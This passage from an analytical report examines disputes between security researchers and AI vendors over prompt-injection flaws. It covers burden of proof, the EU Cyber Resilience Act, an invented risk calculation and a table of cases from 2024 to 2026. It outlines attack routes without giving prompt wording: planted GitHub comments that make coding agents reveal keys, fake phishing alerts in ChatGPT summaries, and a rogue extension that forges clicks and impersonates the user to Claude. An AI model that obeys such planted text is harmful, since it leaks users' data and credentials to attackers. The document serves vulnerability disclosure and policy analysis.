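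The criticism is less fair about the conversation identifiers. Pen Test Partners could not try to open another customer's chat because that test was outside the permitted scope. Outside researchers who follow the rules may therefore be unable to get the evidence needed to confirm a suspected vulnerability. Eurostar's own engineers could have checked this with two test accounts.

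## Who should have to show that an attack is realistic

The dispute over Eurostar's chatbot left open a question that the company could easily have answered but the outside testers were not allowed to settle. When that happens, whether an attack is judged realistic depends on who is responsible for answering the question.

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for a question to be considered. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides, and the side with this burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive. For prompt injection, production means supplying a working example that somebody else can run, and persuasion means convincing the vendor, its customers or the public that the risk is serious.

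Researchers and vendors both confuse whether an attack works with how likely it is to affect users. LayerX had a working attack on Claude Desktop, but the attack needed three settings at once, so LayerX was not justified in citing a figure of 10,000 users. Google made the opposite mistake when it called working attacks on Gemini "theoretical".

The burden of persuasion matters most when nobody has published the deciding fact, such as the share of customers who have switched on a feature. Until someone publishes it, readers should treat the risk as minor if researchers carry the burden and as serious if vendors do.

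### The case for putting the burden on researchers

Checking reports takes skilled people's time. At Microsoft, reproducing and rating a single attack can take two weeks. The person who found the attack has already made it work, so she can write down the steps in far less time than an engineer would need to rediscover them.

This is a good reason to ask her for a working example, but not for more. She has no easy way to learn how many of Microsoft's customers use a feature. An estimate wouldn't save Microsoft any time either, because its engineers would have to look up the figure themselves to check it.

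A second argument is that many reports are weak. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as mldangelo's assessment of the Eurostar findings and the Office 365 IT Pros article that admitted to an instinctive suspicion of researchers' claims. If vendors had to disprove every alarming headline, they would spend much of their time on attacks that threaten nobody. But the quality of other people's reports only helps a vendor decide which to read first, and their weakness is no reason to doubt an attack that the vendor's own engineers have reproduced.

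Some people who report attacks also profit from alarm, because they sell protection against them. Vendors have the opposite incentive, so motive alone isn't enough to determine which side should have the burden of proof. A commercial interest does affect which results a researcher chooses to show, but the remedy is to require her to report how many attempts she made, which she always knows.

### The case for putting it on vendors

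The strongest argument for putting the burden on vendors is that they have the evidence. A company that hosts an assistant can count the customers who have switched on a feature, search the assistant's replies for an attacker's web address and read the source code. An outside researcher usually can't do any of this.

Vendors may lack some of the evidence for good reasons, however. They often have no records from software that customers run themselves, and searching for planted text in a hosted assistant means searching people's private mail. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of digital products, requires products to record relevant internal activity, with a way for users to opt out, but also to process no more data than they need. A heavy burden of proof would give vendors a reason to keep more of their customers' conversations. This objection is strong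 against demands for proof that nobody has exploited a flaw, but much weaker against demands for a count of settings, which doesn't require reading anyone's messages.

Vendors also chose the assistant's powers. Atlassian decided that Rovo could open web addresses, and it earns money from a more capable product. The objection is that choosing a power makes a company answerable for the harm without making the harm more likely. Customers make choices too, such as turning off Claude's confirmation prompts, as Anthropic pointed out. The argument is therefore strongest for default settings, which the vendor alone chose.

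Researchers can't lawfully send planted emails to strangers to see whose data they receive, so a vendor who refuses to act without a real victim is asking for evidence that only a criminal or the vendor itself could collect. Even ordinary testing can be legally risky. EU lawmakers acknowledged in the Act that people who research vulnerabilities could face criminal and civil liability in some member states, and they encouraged governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting them.

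Researchers could recruit volunteers instead. If a hundred people used a test account for a week, researchers would see how often someone asks the question that triggers an attack, and how many carry on after a warning. Readers would have learned more about GrafanaGhost from such a study than from Noma's video. But volunteers may behave more carefully because they know they are being tested, and the study wouldn't show how the vendor's other customers have set up their accounts.

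### Bargury's case against disclosing single injections

Michael Bargury, the co-founder of Zenity who demonstrated attacks on Copilot in 2024, thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. His post *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) makes the following argument:

1. Vendors ask researchers to report successful injections privately, as they would report an ordinary software flaw.
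2. Private reporting helps when the vendor can fix the flaw.
3. Blocking one prompt fixes very little, because another will surface, "often the same day the last one was blocked".
4. Announcing a fix therefore gives customers a false sense of safety, when an attacker who takes control of an agent can still do anything the agent can do.

Bargury concludes that injections demonstrate a design choice, a trade-off between an agent's power and its risk. He wants researchers to treat them like malware. Defenders who find a new malicious program quickly publish its hash, a short fingerprint that lets others recognise the file, instead of reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple and waiting for a fix. He still thinks private disclosure can be appropriate when a vendor has taken a risk without realising it, but says these reports should address the agent's architecture rather than a particular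 prompt.

His third step is mostly right about filters, though he gives no measurements and "the same day" may be too quick. Zenity accepted that Microsoft's Copilot Studio repair stopped its attack but expected other wording to work, and SafeBreach needed less than six months to get past Google's new defences. The step doesn't hold for repairs outside the model. When Microsoft blocked the image route out of Copilot, the block worked whatever the attacker wrote. So a customer who hears that a vendor has fixed an injection needs to know whether the vendor changed a filter or removed a route.

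Publishing the wording of an injection is riskier than publishing a malware hash, because a hash lets people recognise a malicious file without giving them a copy, while anyone who reads the injection can use it. Customers of a hosted assistant also can't install a blocklist of prompts, so publishing the wording would help attackers more than customers. Describing the attack's route without the wording would be closer to what malware researchers do.

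If Bargury is right, the evidence a researcher has to produce changes. She has to show that outside text can reach the agent, that the agent can do something harmful, and that nothing reliably stops the text from causing that harm. One successful prompt illustrates this, and the vendor can't refute her case by showing that the same prompt fails after an update. Her job becomes harder in one respect, because she has to identify the design choice that allowed the attack as well as show a video of it.

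His argument implies that a vendor can't meet the burden of persuasion by blocking a prompt. It has to point to a limit that holds even when the model obeys the attacker. The argument doesn't show how many people are at risk, though, because an agent's architecture determines the worst that can happen to a user but not how many users have given the agent the powers that make it possible. Bargury wants "visceral examples" so that organisations can make informed choices, but a vivid example can also make a rare setup look common, which is what vendors complain about.

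### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act turns part of this argument into law. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. National market surveillance authorities enforce it. Three of its definitions build on one another.

| Term | Definition in the Act | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit | Deal with it without delay, in proportion to the risk |
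| Exploitable vulnerability | One that an attacker could make effective use of "under practical operational conditions" | Not put the product on the market with a known one, on the basis of a risk assessment |
| Actively exploited vulnerability | One with "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" in a system without its owner's permission | Notify the authorities, starting within 24 hours |

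The first definition is broader than most vendors' own. It doesn't require an attack to cross a security boundary that the vendor has named, so Microsoft's reasons for rejecting Russell's Copilot reports would not be enough to show there was no vulnerability.

#### Practical operational conditions

A vulnerability is exploitable if someone could use it in an attack, so the fact that nobody has done so is not a defence at this stage. Objections that an attack needs the user's cooperation or unusual settings are still relevant, because they concern the conditions under which it works.

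The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that some vulnerabilities work only in theoretical conditions, such as in a laboratory or a simulation. They suggest considering whether the product runs the vulnerable code, what access the attacker needs and whether other controls already prevent the attack. In their example, an attacker can bypass a smartphone's password check only by holding the phone and tampering with it, for instance with a laser. The manufacturer may conclude that this vulnerability is not exploitable.

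Most of the disputed prompt injections look quite different from the laser attack. A researcher who emails planted text to her own account on the released product stands in for the victim, but the product, the email and the request are the same as a customer's. Comparing her test to a laboratory experiment is fairer when she has changed settings that few people would change.

Two other definitions limit a manufacturer's use of the objection about settings. The Act bases a product's intended purpose partly on the manufacturer's promotional materials, so a manufacturer would struggle to call a setup unusual after advertising it, as Microsoft advertised McKinsey's agent. Risk assessments must also cover "reasonably foreseeable use", including use that results from foreseeable human behaviour, and approving a trust dialog out of habit could well qualify.

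A manufacturer can't settle the question with its own threat model either. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's final guidance, manufacturers must measure risk against the Act's requirement of an appropriate level of cybersecurity, not against their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs.

#### Who has to show what under the Act

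The European Commission's March 2026 draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* explains when a manufacturer "knows" of an exploitable vulnerability. A listing in a public database such as the CVE list is enough, and prominent reports in reliable media or a researcher's private report may be. The Commission adds that a report doesn't by itself show that a flaw is exploitable in practice, and that the manufacturer has to investigate and confirm whether the flaw is exploitable in its product.

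The Act also requires manufacturers to give an authority everything needed to show that their products comply, if the authority states its reasons for asking. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine of up to €5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor doesn't risk that fine by telling a journalist it has seen no sign of harm. Only the authority can demand the evidence, so a researcher whose report the vendor has rejected has no right to see it, though she can notify a national computer security team or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

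Manufacturers may still decline to repair a flaw. European Commission officials give the example of a Wi-Fi router that contains vulnerable code it never runs. The manufacturer documents the flaw, needn't issue a special update, and may remove the code in the next regular release. A vendor that rejected a prompt injection report on similar grounds would have to record its reasons, rather than just send the finder a short "by design" reply.

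Applied literally, the rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities could cause trouble for every AI assistant, since vendors agree that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data. The Commission's draft avoids this by letting the manufacturer weigh severity, exploitability and impact before deciding whether it can sell the product securely. The final guidance is less favorable to vendors in one respect, because according to Orrick, a manufacturer that can't adequately reduce a risk may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. This is close to Bargury's view that the important question is what powers the agent has.

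#### Reliable evidence of exploitation

The duty to notify depends on a much stricter test, which is active exploitation. The Act's preamble describes this as a case where the manufacturer establishes that a malicious actor used the flaw to cause a security breach. It exempts vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing, so a researcher's proof of concept doesn't trigger the duty, however well it works.

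Once a manufacturer becomes aware of active exploitation, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to supply more detail. Its final report is due within two weeks after a fix is available. According to the independent guide *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026), a manufacturer is "aware" once an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. The guide notes that ENISA's reporting platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware.

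This test, like a vendor's statement that it has no evidence of exploitation, favours a company that never searches its records, because that company will have nothing to report. The Act partly addresses this by requiring products to record relevant activity and manufacturers to test them regularly, but those duties begin later than the duty to notify.

#### Dates and hosted assistants

The duty to notify began on 11 September 2026 and also covers products already on sale. The other main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and they cover products placed on the market before then only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, another law firm's summary of the final guidance, an update can count as a substantial modification if it adds cybersecurity risks that the original assessment did not foresee. Letting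 an existing chat program run commands might qualify.

Whether the Act covers an AI assistant depends largely on how customers get it. The Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but generally not software they only access remotely. It does cover a remote service if a covered product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer designed the service or had it designed under its responsibility.

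| How the customer uses the assistant | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| An installed program, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code | Yes, if sold or supplied commercially in the EU |
| A browser extension | Yes, on the same condition |
| The manufacturer's own hosted model, which its installed app needs in order to answer | Probably, as part of the app |
| Another company's model, which an installed coding tool calls | Probably not as part of the tool, though the toolmaker must still secure its own product |
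| A hosted assistant that people can reach only through a web browser | Generally not |
| A general-purpose voice assistant for the home | Yes, and it faces stricter checks |

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Cyber Resilience Act authoritatively, and the Commission's guidance is not binding. The table's middle rows are the least certain, and they matter a lot for these disputes. If a vendor offers the same hosted assistant through an app and a website, the Act may cover the service because of the app, and a repair would also protect website users. A company that offers only the website could face the same attack but have no duty under the Act. Large cloud providers have separate duties under another EU law, and the Commission may publish guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the EU's AI Act.

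### Dividing the burden

The arguments for each side concern different facts. Researchers can measure how often a model obeys planted text, and with volunteers they can estimate how often people make the triggering request. Usually only the vendor can count the customers who have the necessary settings. A sensible division gives each side the facts it can get:

1. The researcher shows a complete chain, from planted text to harm, on a stated configuration. She lists every setting that differs from the default, what the user did, and how many attempts succeeded out of how many.
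2. The vendor either fixes the flaw or explains, with data, why its users are not exposed. It can give the share of customers with those settings, or name a control that breaks the chain and show that it works.
3. If the vendor does neither, readers may assume that the configuration is reasonably common, unless the researcher's own description makes that implausible.

The third step puts the burden of persuasion on the vendor, but only after the researcher has met the burden of production. Noma had not fully met the burden of production for GrafanaGhost, because its account did not explain what made the assistant read the planted text.

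#### An invented example

Suppose a company hosts an email assistant with 2 million users. A researcher finds that text planted in an email can make the assistant send private messages to an outside server when its user asks for a summary of new mail. The attack works only if the user has switched on a setting that lets the assistant open links by itself. In the researcher's tests on a new account, it works 10 out of 50 times.

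The company's records show that 60% of users ask for such a summary in any given week. If an attacker sends the email to 10,000 users chosen at random, the expected number of thefts is

Thefts = 10,000 × share with the setting on × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1,200 × share with the setting on

| Share with the setting on | Users exposed | Expected thefts per 10,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 200 | 0.12 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 6 |
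| 5% | 100,000 | 60 |
| 40% | 800,000 | 480 |

The researcher's evidence is the same in every row. Her 10 successes in 50 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 33%, which gives between 3 and 10 thefts in the second row. Uncertainty about her figure changes the result about threefold, while the company's figure changes it by a factor of 4,000 from the top row to the bottom. Asking the company for that figure would help much more than asking her for another 500 attempts.

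If 0.01% of the company's users have the setting on, the company can reasonably say that the attack threatens very few people. It could also email those 200 users and advise them to turn the setting off. At 0.5%, it could truthfully announce that 99.5% of its users are not exposed, but 10,000 people would still be exposed. At 40%, it could not truthfully call the setup unusual.

An average can also hide a concentrated risk. If an administrator switches on the setting for all 500 employees of one firm, an attacker who emails all of them can expect 500 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 60 thefts, even if hardly anyone else uses the setting. The company should therefore say whether exposed users are scattered or grouped, because a criminal can target a particular firm.

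#### Problems with the division

Vendors may call usage figures confidential, but a rough figure such as "below 0.1%" or "more than a quarter" would settle most arguments because the rows in the table are so far apart. A vendor could still choose its data selectively, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. For products under the Cyber Resilience Act, an authority could ask for the underlying records, with a fine for misleading answers. For other products, the vendor could let an independent auditor check the count.

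Requiring a researcher to demonstrate the complete attack chain may be unfair when she can't lawfully test one link, as Pen Test Partners found. She should then be able to state which link she didn't test and why, and the vendor should test it. This exception should cover only links that the rules bar her from testing, because researchers could otherwise use it to skip the difficult parts.

Bargury's argument raises another problem, because the vendor might block one step of the attack, such as the connection to the researcher's server, and leave many similar routes open. Its answer should therefore cover other ways to cause the same harm. In the invented case, that means any other way the assistant can send data out.

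Sometimes fixing the flaw will be less work for the vendor than collecting the figures, and the vendor can fix it while still disputing the risk, as Grafana Labs did.

The vendor's figure also goes out of date. Suppose the company in the example accurately reports that 0.5% of users have the setting on, then makes it the default a year later. The expected thefts rise from 6 per 10,000 emails to nearly 1,200. The company should date its figure and count again before it changes the default.

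## How the disputes ended

In the disputes from 2024 to 2026, no vendor seems to have published the share of its customers whom an attack could reach. Most disputes ended instead with a decision by the vendor about what to do with the report. Vendors have made eight kinds of decision:

- Fixing the flaw and acknowledging it, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak and Reprompt.
- Fixing the flaw while denying that it was serious, as Grafana Labs did with GrafanaGhost. Google likewise called the calendar attacks on Gemini "theoretical" while giving the repairs high priority.
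- Paying the finder without issuing a CVE or a public notice.
- Closing the report as expected behaviour or out of scope, as Microsoft did with Tenable's and Russell's reports on its Copilot products.
- Closing the report as a duplicate of an earlier one.
- Leaving the report unanswered, as Atlassian did with PromptArmor's after an initial thank-you.
- Releasing a fix that the finder calls incomplete.
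- Retiring the feature.

A fix shows that the vendor found something worth changing. A report closed without a fix is harder to interpret, because the vendor may have ruled the attack out of scope without judging how dangerous it was.

### Bounties without a CVE

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs on software projects, and developers use it to have AI agents review proposed code and sort bug reports. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on these agents that he calls Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him, and that the attack worked on products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The attacker writes instructions in a comment, a bug report or the title of a proposed change. The agent reads them as it works and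 reveals the project's access keys.

According to Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reposted, Anthropic raised the flaw's CVSS score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. Microsoft offers 80 times as much for a well-documented Critical prompt injection in Copilot. Anthropic told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which explains the small payment better than the score does. On that view, the flaw is severe but protecting against it is the project owner's job.

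Anthropic blocked a command that lists running programs and added security advice to the documentation. Blocking the command is a narrow fix, because Linux has other ways to read the settings where keys are stored.

Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that all three companies paid bounties and none issued a CVE or a public advisory. The lack of notice matters more here than it would for a hosted assistant, which the vendor can fix on its own servers. Projects often pin the version of a GitHub action they use, so a project owner who never hears about a fix may keep running the old version.

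### ChatGPhish and three reasons for closing a report

In *ChatGPhish*, the security company Permiso had ChatGPT summarise a web page to which an attacker had added instructions. ChatGPT gave a genuine summary, then added a fake account alert with a working link. In another version, the alert contains a QR code, so the victim opens the attacker's site on her phone, where her computer's protections can't check the address. The image also loads automatically, which gives the attacker the victim's network address, her browser and the time she read the summary.

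Permiso reported this to OpenAI on 29 April 2026. OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible" the next day because it lacked detail. On 1 May Permiso sent a new version with more detailed steps and screenshots, which OpenAI first classified as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate. Permiso followed up on 7 May about the wider impact and published on 29 May.

Permiso may have contributed to the first rejection. The title of its original report claimed both data exfiltration and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs inside a trusted website. The published demonstrations show no code running and no theft of chats or files, so someone checking the first report may have looked for an effect that wasn't there. Permiso dropped the scripting claim from the revised title.

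OpenAI's later answers are harder to reconcile. "Not Applicable" suggests that the report described nothing OpenAI needed to handle, while "duplicate" means somebody had already reported the same thing. The finder also can't tell from a duplicate label whether the company accepted the earlier report, rejected it or is working on a fix. OpenAI could have made a clearer case by repeating the objection Google made to FireTail, but that objection would be just as weak here because the fake alert appears in ChatGPT's own reply.

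According to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026), The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day Permiso published. That contradicts the "Not Reproducible" label but doesn't show whether the report was a duplicate. Permiso's timeline ends without a fix, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced one since.

### Fixes that researchers call incomplete

Vendors sometimes finish a fix that was incomplete at first. In April 2025 Tenable reported that a link could carry an attacker's text into ChatGPT, much as Reprompt later did with Copilot. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) records that OpenAI had released a fix to all users by 30 April and that Tenable found the problem still there on 6 May. OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas two days later and was still working on the problem in June. The advisory lists the eventual changes as a better check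 on web addresses and a block on automatically submitted requests. The two companies didn't have to settle whether the attack was realistic, because OpenAI had kept the case open and Tenable could test again.

Anthropic's Chrome extension led to a longer dispute. The extension lets Claude read pages and act on sites where the user is already signed in. In April 2026 LayerX found that the extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai without checking who had put the script there, so another extension could give Claude orders. LayerX used this flaw, which it named ClaudeBleed, to share a Google Drive file with an outsider, send email and copy private source code.

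LayerX says the attack needs no user interaction, but the victim must first have installed the malicious extension. Microsoft objected that Bargury's attack required prior access. Anthropic could have made the same objection to LayerX's attack, but it would be weaker here because the extension had no declared permissions and got its access to Gmail and Google Drive through Claude.

On 28 April, a day after LayerX's report, Anthropic replied that the report was a duplicate and that its next release would remove the code that accepted the commands. The version it released on 6 May kept that code but added approval steps. LayerX found that these steps had no effect in "Act without asking" mode. It also says a malicious extension could open a separate Claude panel that skipped approval even for users who had kept the default mode, "Ask before acting".

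#### Outside confirmation and a further report

Anthropic tightened the extension again in May, limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that another company, Manifold Security, then found that a script could start one of these tasks by faking a mouse click. Three of the tasks read the user's email, latest document or calendar. In the default mode the user still had to approve the task, so Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 in that mode and 9.6 for users who had switched approvals off.

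Anthropic closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". LayerX's claim that the first fix was incomplete is therefore no longer in dispute. Anthropic later marked the issue as resolved in its internal record. The Hacker News unpacked Anthropic's 7 July release of the extension and found that it still did not check whether a click came from a person. Manifold says a single line of code would add this check.

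Manifold's finding is better supported than its severity score of 9.6. LayerX got data out by telling Claude where to send it, but an extension limited to nine fixed tasks can't add that instruction. Other extensions also can't access Claude's side panel, as LayerX had found. The Hacker News describes how a fake click makes Claude read the victim's email, but it doesn't describe any step that sends the email to the attacker. Manifold has shown that an attacker can start the task, which is a real defect, but a near-maximum score implies that the attacker can also steal data.

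Anthropic made the extension generally available on 26 August with a new safeguard. Clubic's *Sur Chrome, Claude Cowork peut désormais lire et interagir avec vos onglets* presents the safeguard as a response to Manifold's findings. Before Claude takes a sensitive action, a separate check compares the action with what the user originally asked for and blocks it if the two don't match. This should help against text planted in a web page, but probably less against a forged request, because Claude's actions would match the request it had received.

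@IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供* (2026) reports Anthropic's test results for the new defences. A team of professional attackers wrote 129 scenarios, and Anthropic ran each ten times. Without extra defences, 17.6% of attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. With all the defences on, none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. These tests concern instructions hidden in web content, so they don't cover a rival program posing as the user. Since the release, Claude by default approves actions it considers safe, so the approval box that lowered Manifold's score to 7.7 may no longer appear.

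### Retiring the feature

Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described how an extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run programs on the user's machine, or on another computer signed in to the same account. His test used four prompts and automatic clicks on the "Allow" buttons to open the Calculator program. When Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package, the extension posed as the user and reassured it.

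Weizman reported the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman published on 4 November and wrote that the flaw would remain exploitable until Dispatch was gone. Lyons, in *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw*, stresses that Anthropic had done nothing to fix it since May. Her headline is fair about those months, but it understates the planned outcome, because an attacker can't bypass the removal of a feature by rewording a prompt.

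Weizman objects that Anthropic is keeping the same design in two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork. Both let a web session direct an agent on the user's computer, and he says the same attack works on them. If so, Anthropic has accepted the risk as a flaw in one product but treats it as a normal feature of two others. His employer, Forever Security, argues in the same article that companies should control their employees' extensions and AI agents. Weizman left a fuller account of the wider problem for a later article.

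### Publishing when time runs out

A researcher who can't get a vendor to fix a flaw can still set a date for publishing it. Rehberger did this in August 2025, when he published a report a day on AI tools. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists the first fifteen, which cover ten products. Vendors had fixed some of the flaws, but in "an alarming number of cases" they missed Rehberger's 90- or 120-day deadline.

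Willison thinks that fixing most of the unfixed flaws would have made the tools much less useful. His list offers some support for this. The code editor Cursor could leak data by loading an outside image inside a diagram. That flaw received a CVE, and few customers would miss such images. By contrast, several coding agents could run commands and contact any website, which is much of the reason people use them.

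Google's Jules doesn't fit the explanation as well. It still followed instructions in invisible text when Rehberger published, although Google had known of the weakness for over a year and a filter would have barely affected users. Some reported weaknesses may therefore go unfixed because the vendor gives them low priority, even when a fix has little downside.

Researchers also give companies very different amounts of time before publishing. PromptArmor waited 74 days on Rovo, and Permiso waited 30 on ChatGPhish. Permiso had less reason to wait because OpenAI had already closed the report.

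### Disputing a CVE

A vendor can't remove a CVE just by disagreeing with it. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE list, can correct an entry, mark it as disputed or withdraw it. Grafana Labs' *CVE-2022-32276 and CVE-2022-32275* (2022) shows how a challenge starts, in a case that had nothing to do with AI:

1. Someone privately reported that Grafana's "not found" page showed menus that people normally see only after logging in. Grafana Labs replied that this was a confusing display and not a security problem.
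2. The reporter went public, and two CVEs appeared. Grafana Labs learned of them from its routine check of social media.
3. The company asked MITRE to reconsider both entries. It published its reasons and opened public discussions about improving the page.
4. On 14 June one of the CVEs received a severity score of 7.5. Grafana Labs reviewed the matter again, found no loss of confidentiality and asked MITRE to reconsider the score too.

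Grafana Labs argued that seeing the menus does not give anyone access to data, because every visitor's browser receives the whole interface, whether or not the visitor has logged in. The steps for reproducing one flaw mentioned a system file that lists a computer's users, but the CVE contained no claim that anyone could read it.

The company chose the most effective judgement to contest. A score of 7.5 is what CVSS 3.1 gives a flaw that anyone can exploit over the network without effort and that causes a high loss of confidentiality and no other harm:

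Base score = 3.887 + (6.42 × 0.56) = 7.48, which becomes 7.5

If the flaw reveals nothing confidential, its impact subscore is zero, and CVSS then sets the whole score to zero. If Grafana Labs had instead argued that the attack required user interaction, the score would have fallen only to 6.5.

The same arithmetic applies to prompt injection. Vendors mostly argue that an attack requires the user's cooperation or unusual settings, and neither condition can reduce a CVSS score to zero.

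### How often each way of settling a dispute appears

None of the 22 cases in the table below involved a public challenge to a CVE, partly because few of them have one. The table also records no mediation by a coordination centre such as CERT/CC. PromptArmor's report on Rovo, which went unanswered for more than two months, would have been a natural case for mediation.

Outsiders checked the finding in two cases. The Register reran ChatGPhish, and The Hacker News examined the code of Anthropic's extension. Both checks made the researchers' claims more credible, but neither led directly to a confirmed fix.

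In four cases the researcher went back to the vendor with more evidence. OpenAI changed its mind about Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's memory after he showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT send out everything the user typed. It also reworked its defences after Tenable showed that the link attack still worked. Tenable's second test of the file-name attack on Copilot Chat and Permiso's revised ChatGPhish report did not lead to fixes. Both gave better proof of an effect already reported, whereas Rehberger had shown a more harmful effect and Tenable's link evidence concerned a problem that OpenAI had already agreed to fix.

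Journalists covered most of the cases, but it is hard to show that their articles changed a vendor's decision. Many of the articles repeat the researcher's account. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover*, for example, relies on LayerX for its claim that the fix was partial. Anthropic announced its new check about a month after The Hacker News published its own findings, but the timing may be a coincidence, since Anthropic was also preparing the extension's general release.

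### The cases and their status in late 2026

The table includes several reported attacks that vendors fixed without publicly objecting. "None public" means the vendor is not on record as disputing the attack. Where a vendor has announced nothing further, the last column gives the latest known position.

| Case | Date | Vendor's objection | What the vendor did | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
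| Bargury, Copilot for Microsoft 365 | Aug 2024 | The attacker already controls the account | Recommended monitoring and existing controls | No specific fix on record |
| Rehberger, ChatGPT memory | May–Sep 2024 | A model safety issue, not a security one | Blocked the exfiltration route after a second demonstration | Route closed |
| Rehberger, Gemini memory | Dec 2024–Feb 2025 | Needs phishing, has little impact, doesn't scale | Rated likelihood and impact low | Simple delayed triggers failed in SafeBreach's later tests |
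| Zenity, Copilot Studio replica | Feb–Apr 2025 | None public | Fixed it and paid $8,000 | Original attack blocked; Zenity expected other wording to work |
| Tenable, links into ChatGPT | Apr–Jun 2025 | None public | Fixed it, then reworked the fix | Fixed, according to Tenable's advisory |
| Aim Security, EchoLeak | Jun 2025 | None public | Fixed it on its own servers | Fixed; CVE scored 9.3 |
| Nassi and colleagues, calendar attacks on Gemini | Feb–Aug 2025 | "Theoretical" | Added confirmations, link checks and a classifier | SafeBreach got past the new defences |
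| SafeBreach, notifications read by Gemini | Aug–Nov 2025 | None public | Improved its classifier | Mitigated, according to Google |
| Rehberger, ten AI tools | Aug 2025 | Varied | Some vendors fixed the flaws, others did not | Mixed |
| FireTail, hidden text in Gemini | Sep 2025 | Only social engineering | Took no action | Gemini still read such text in 2026 |
| Tenable, file names in Copilot Chat | Oct 2025 | Matches the design of Workspace Trust | Declined to fix it | New folders open in Restricted Mode since June 2026 |
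| Tenable, file names in Windsurf | 2025 | Workspace Trust partly mitigates it | Said it was considering a solution | CVE scored 4.6; no full fix on record |
| Varonis, Reprompt | Jan 2026 | None public | Fixed it | Fixed |
| Russell, Copilot | Jan 2026 | Out of scope under its published criteria | Closed the reports | Closed |
| LayerX, Claude Desktop Extensions | Feb 2026 | Outside the threat model; the user granted permission | Declined to fix it | No change on record |
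| Noma, GrafanaGhost | Apr 2026 | The user must insist despite warnings | Patched the image check | Fixed; the user's role is still in dispute |
| Guan, agents on GitHub Actions | Apr 2026 | Anthropic: not designed to resist prompt injection | All three vendors paid; Anthropic blocked one command | No CVE or advisory on record |
| LayerX, Claude's Chrome extension | Apr–May 2026 | Duplicate, with a fix on the way | Added approvals, then limited callers to nine tasks | New check on actions since August; no full fix confirmed |
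| Permiso, ChatGPhish | Apr–May 2026 | Not reproducible, then not applicable, then duplicate | Closed the report | No fix on record |
| Manifold, forged clicks in the Chrome extension | May–Jul 2026 | The problem was already under review | Closed the reports | Flaw still present in July; no later fix confirmed |
| PromptArmor, Rovo | May–Aug 2026 | None public | Stopped replying | Unanswered |
| Weizman, Claude Dispatch | May–Nov 2026 | None; accepted as valid | Chose to retire the feature | Retirement under way; similar features remain |
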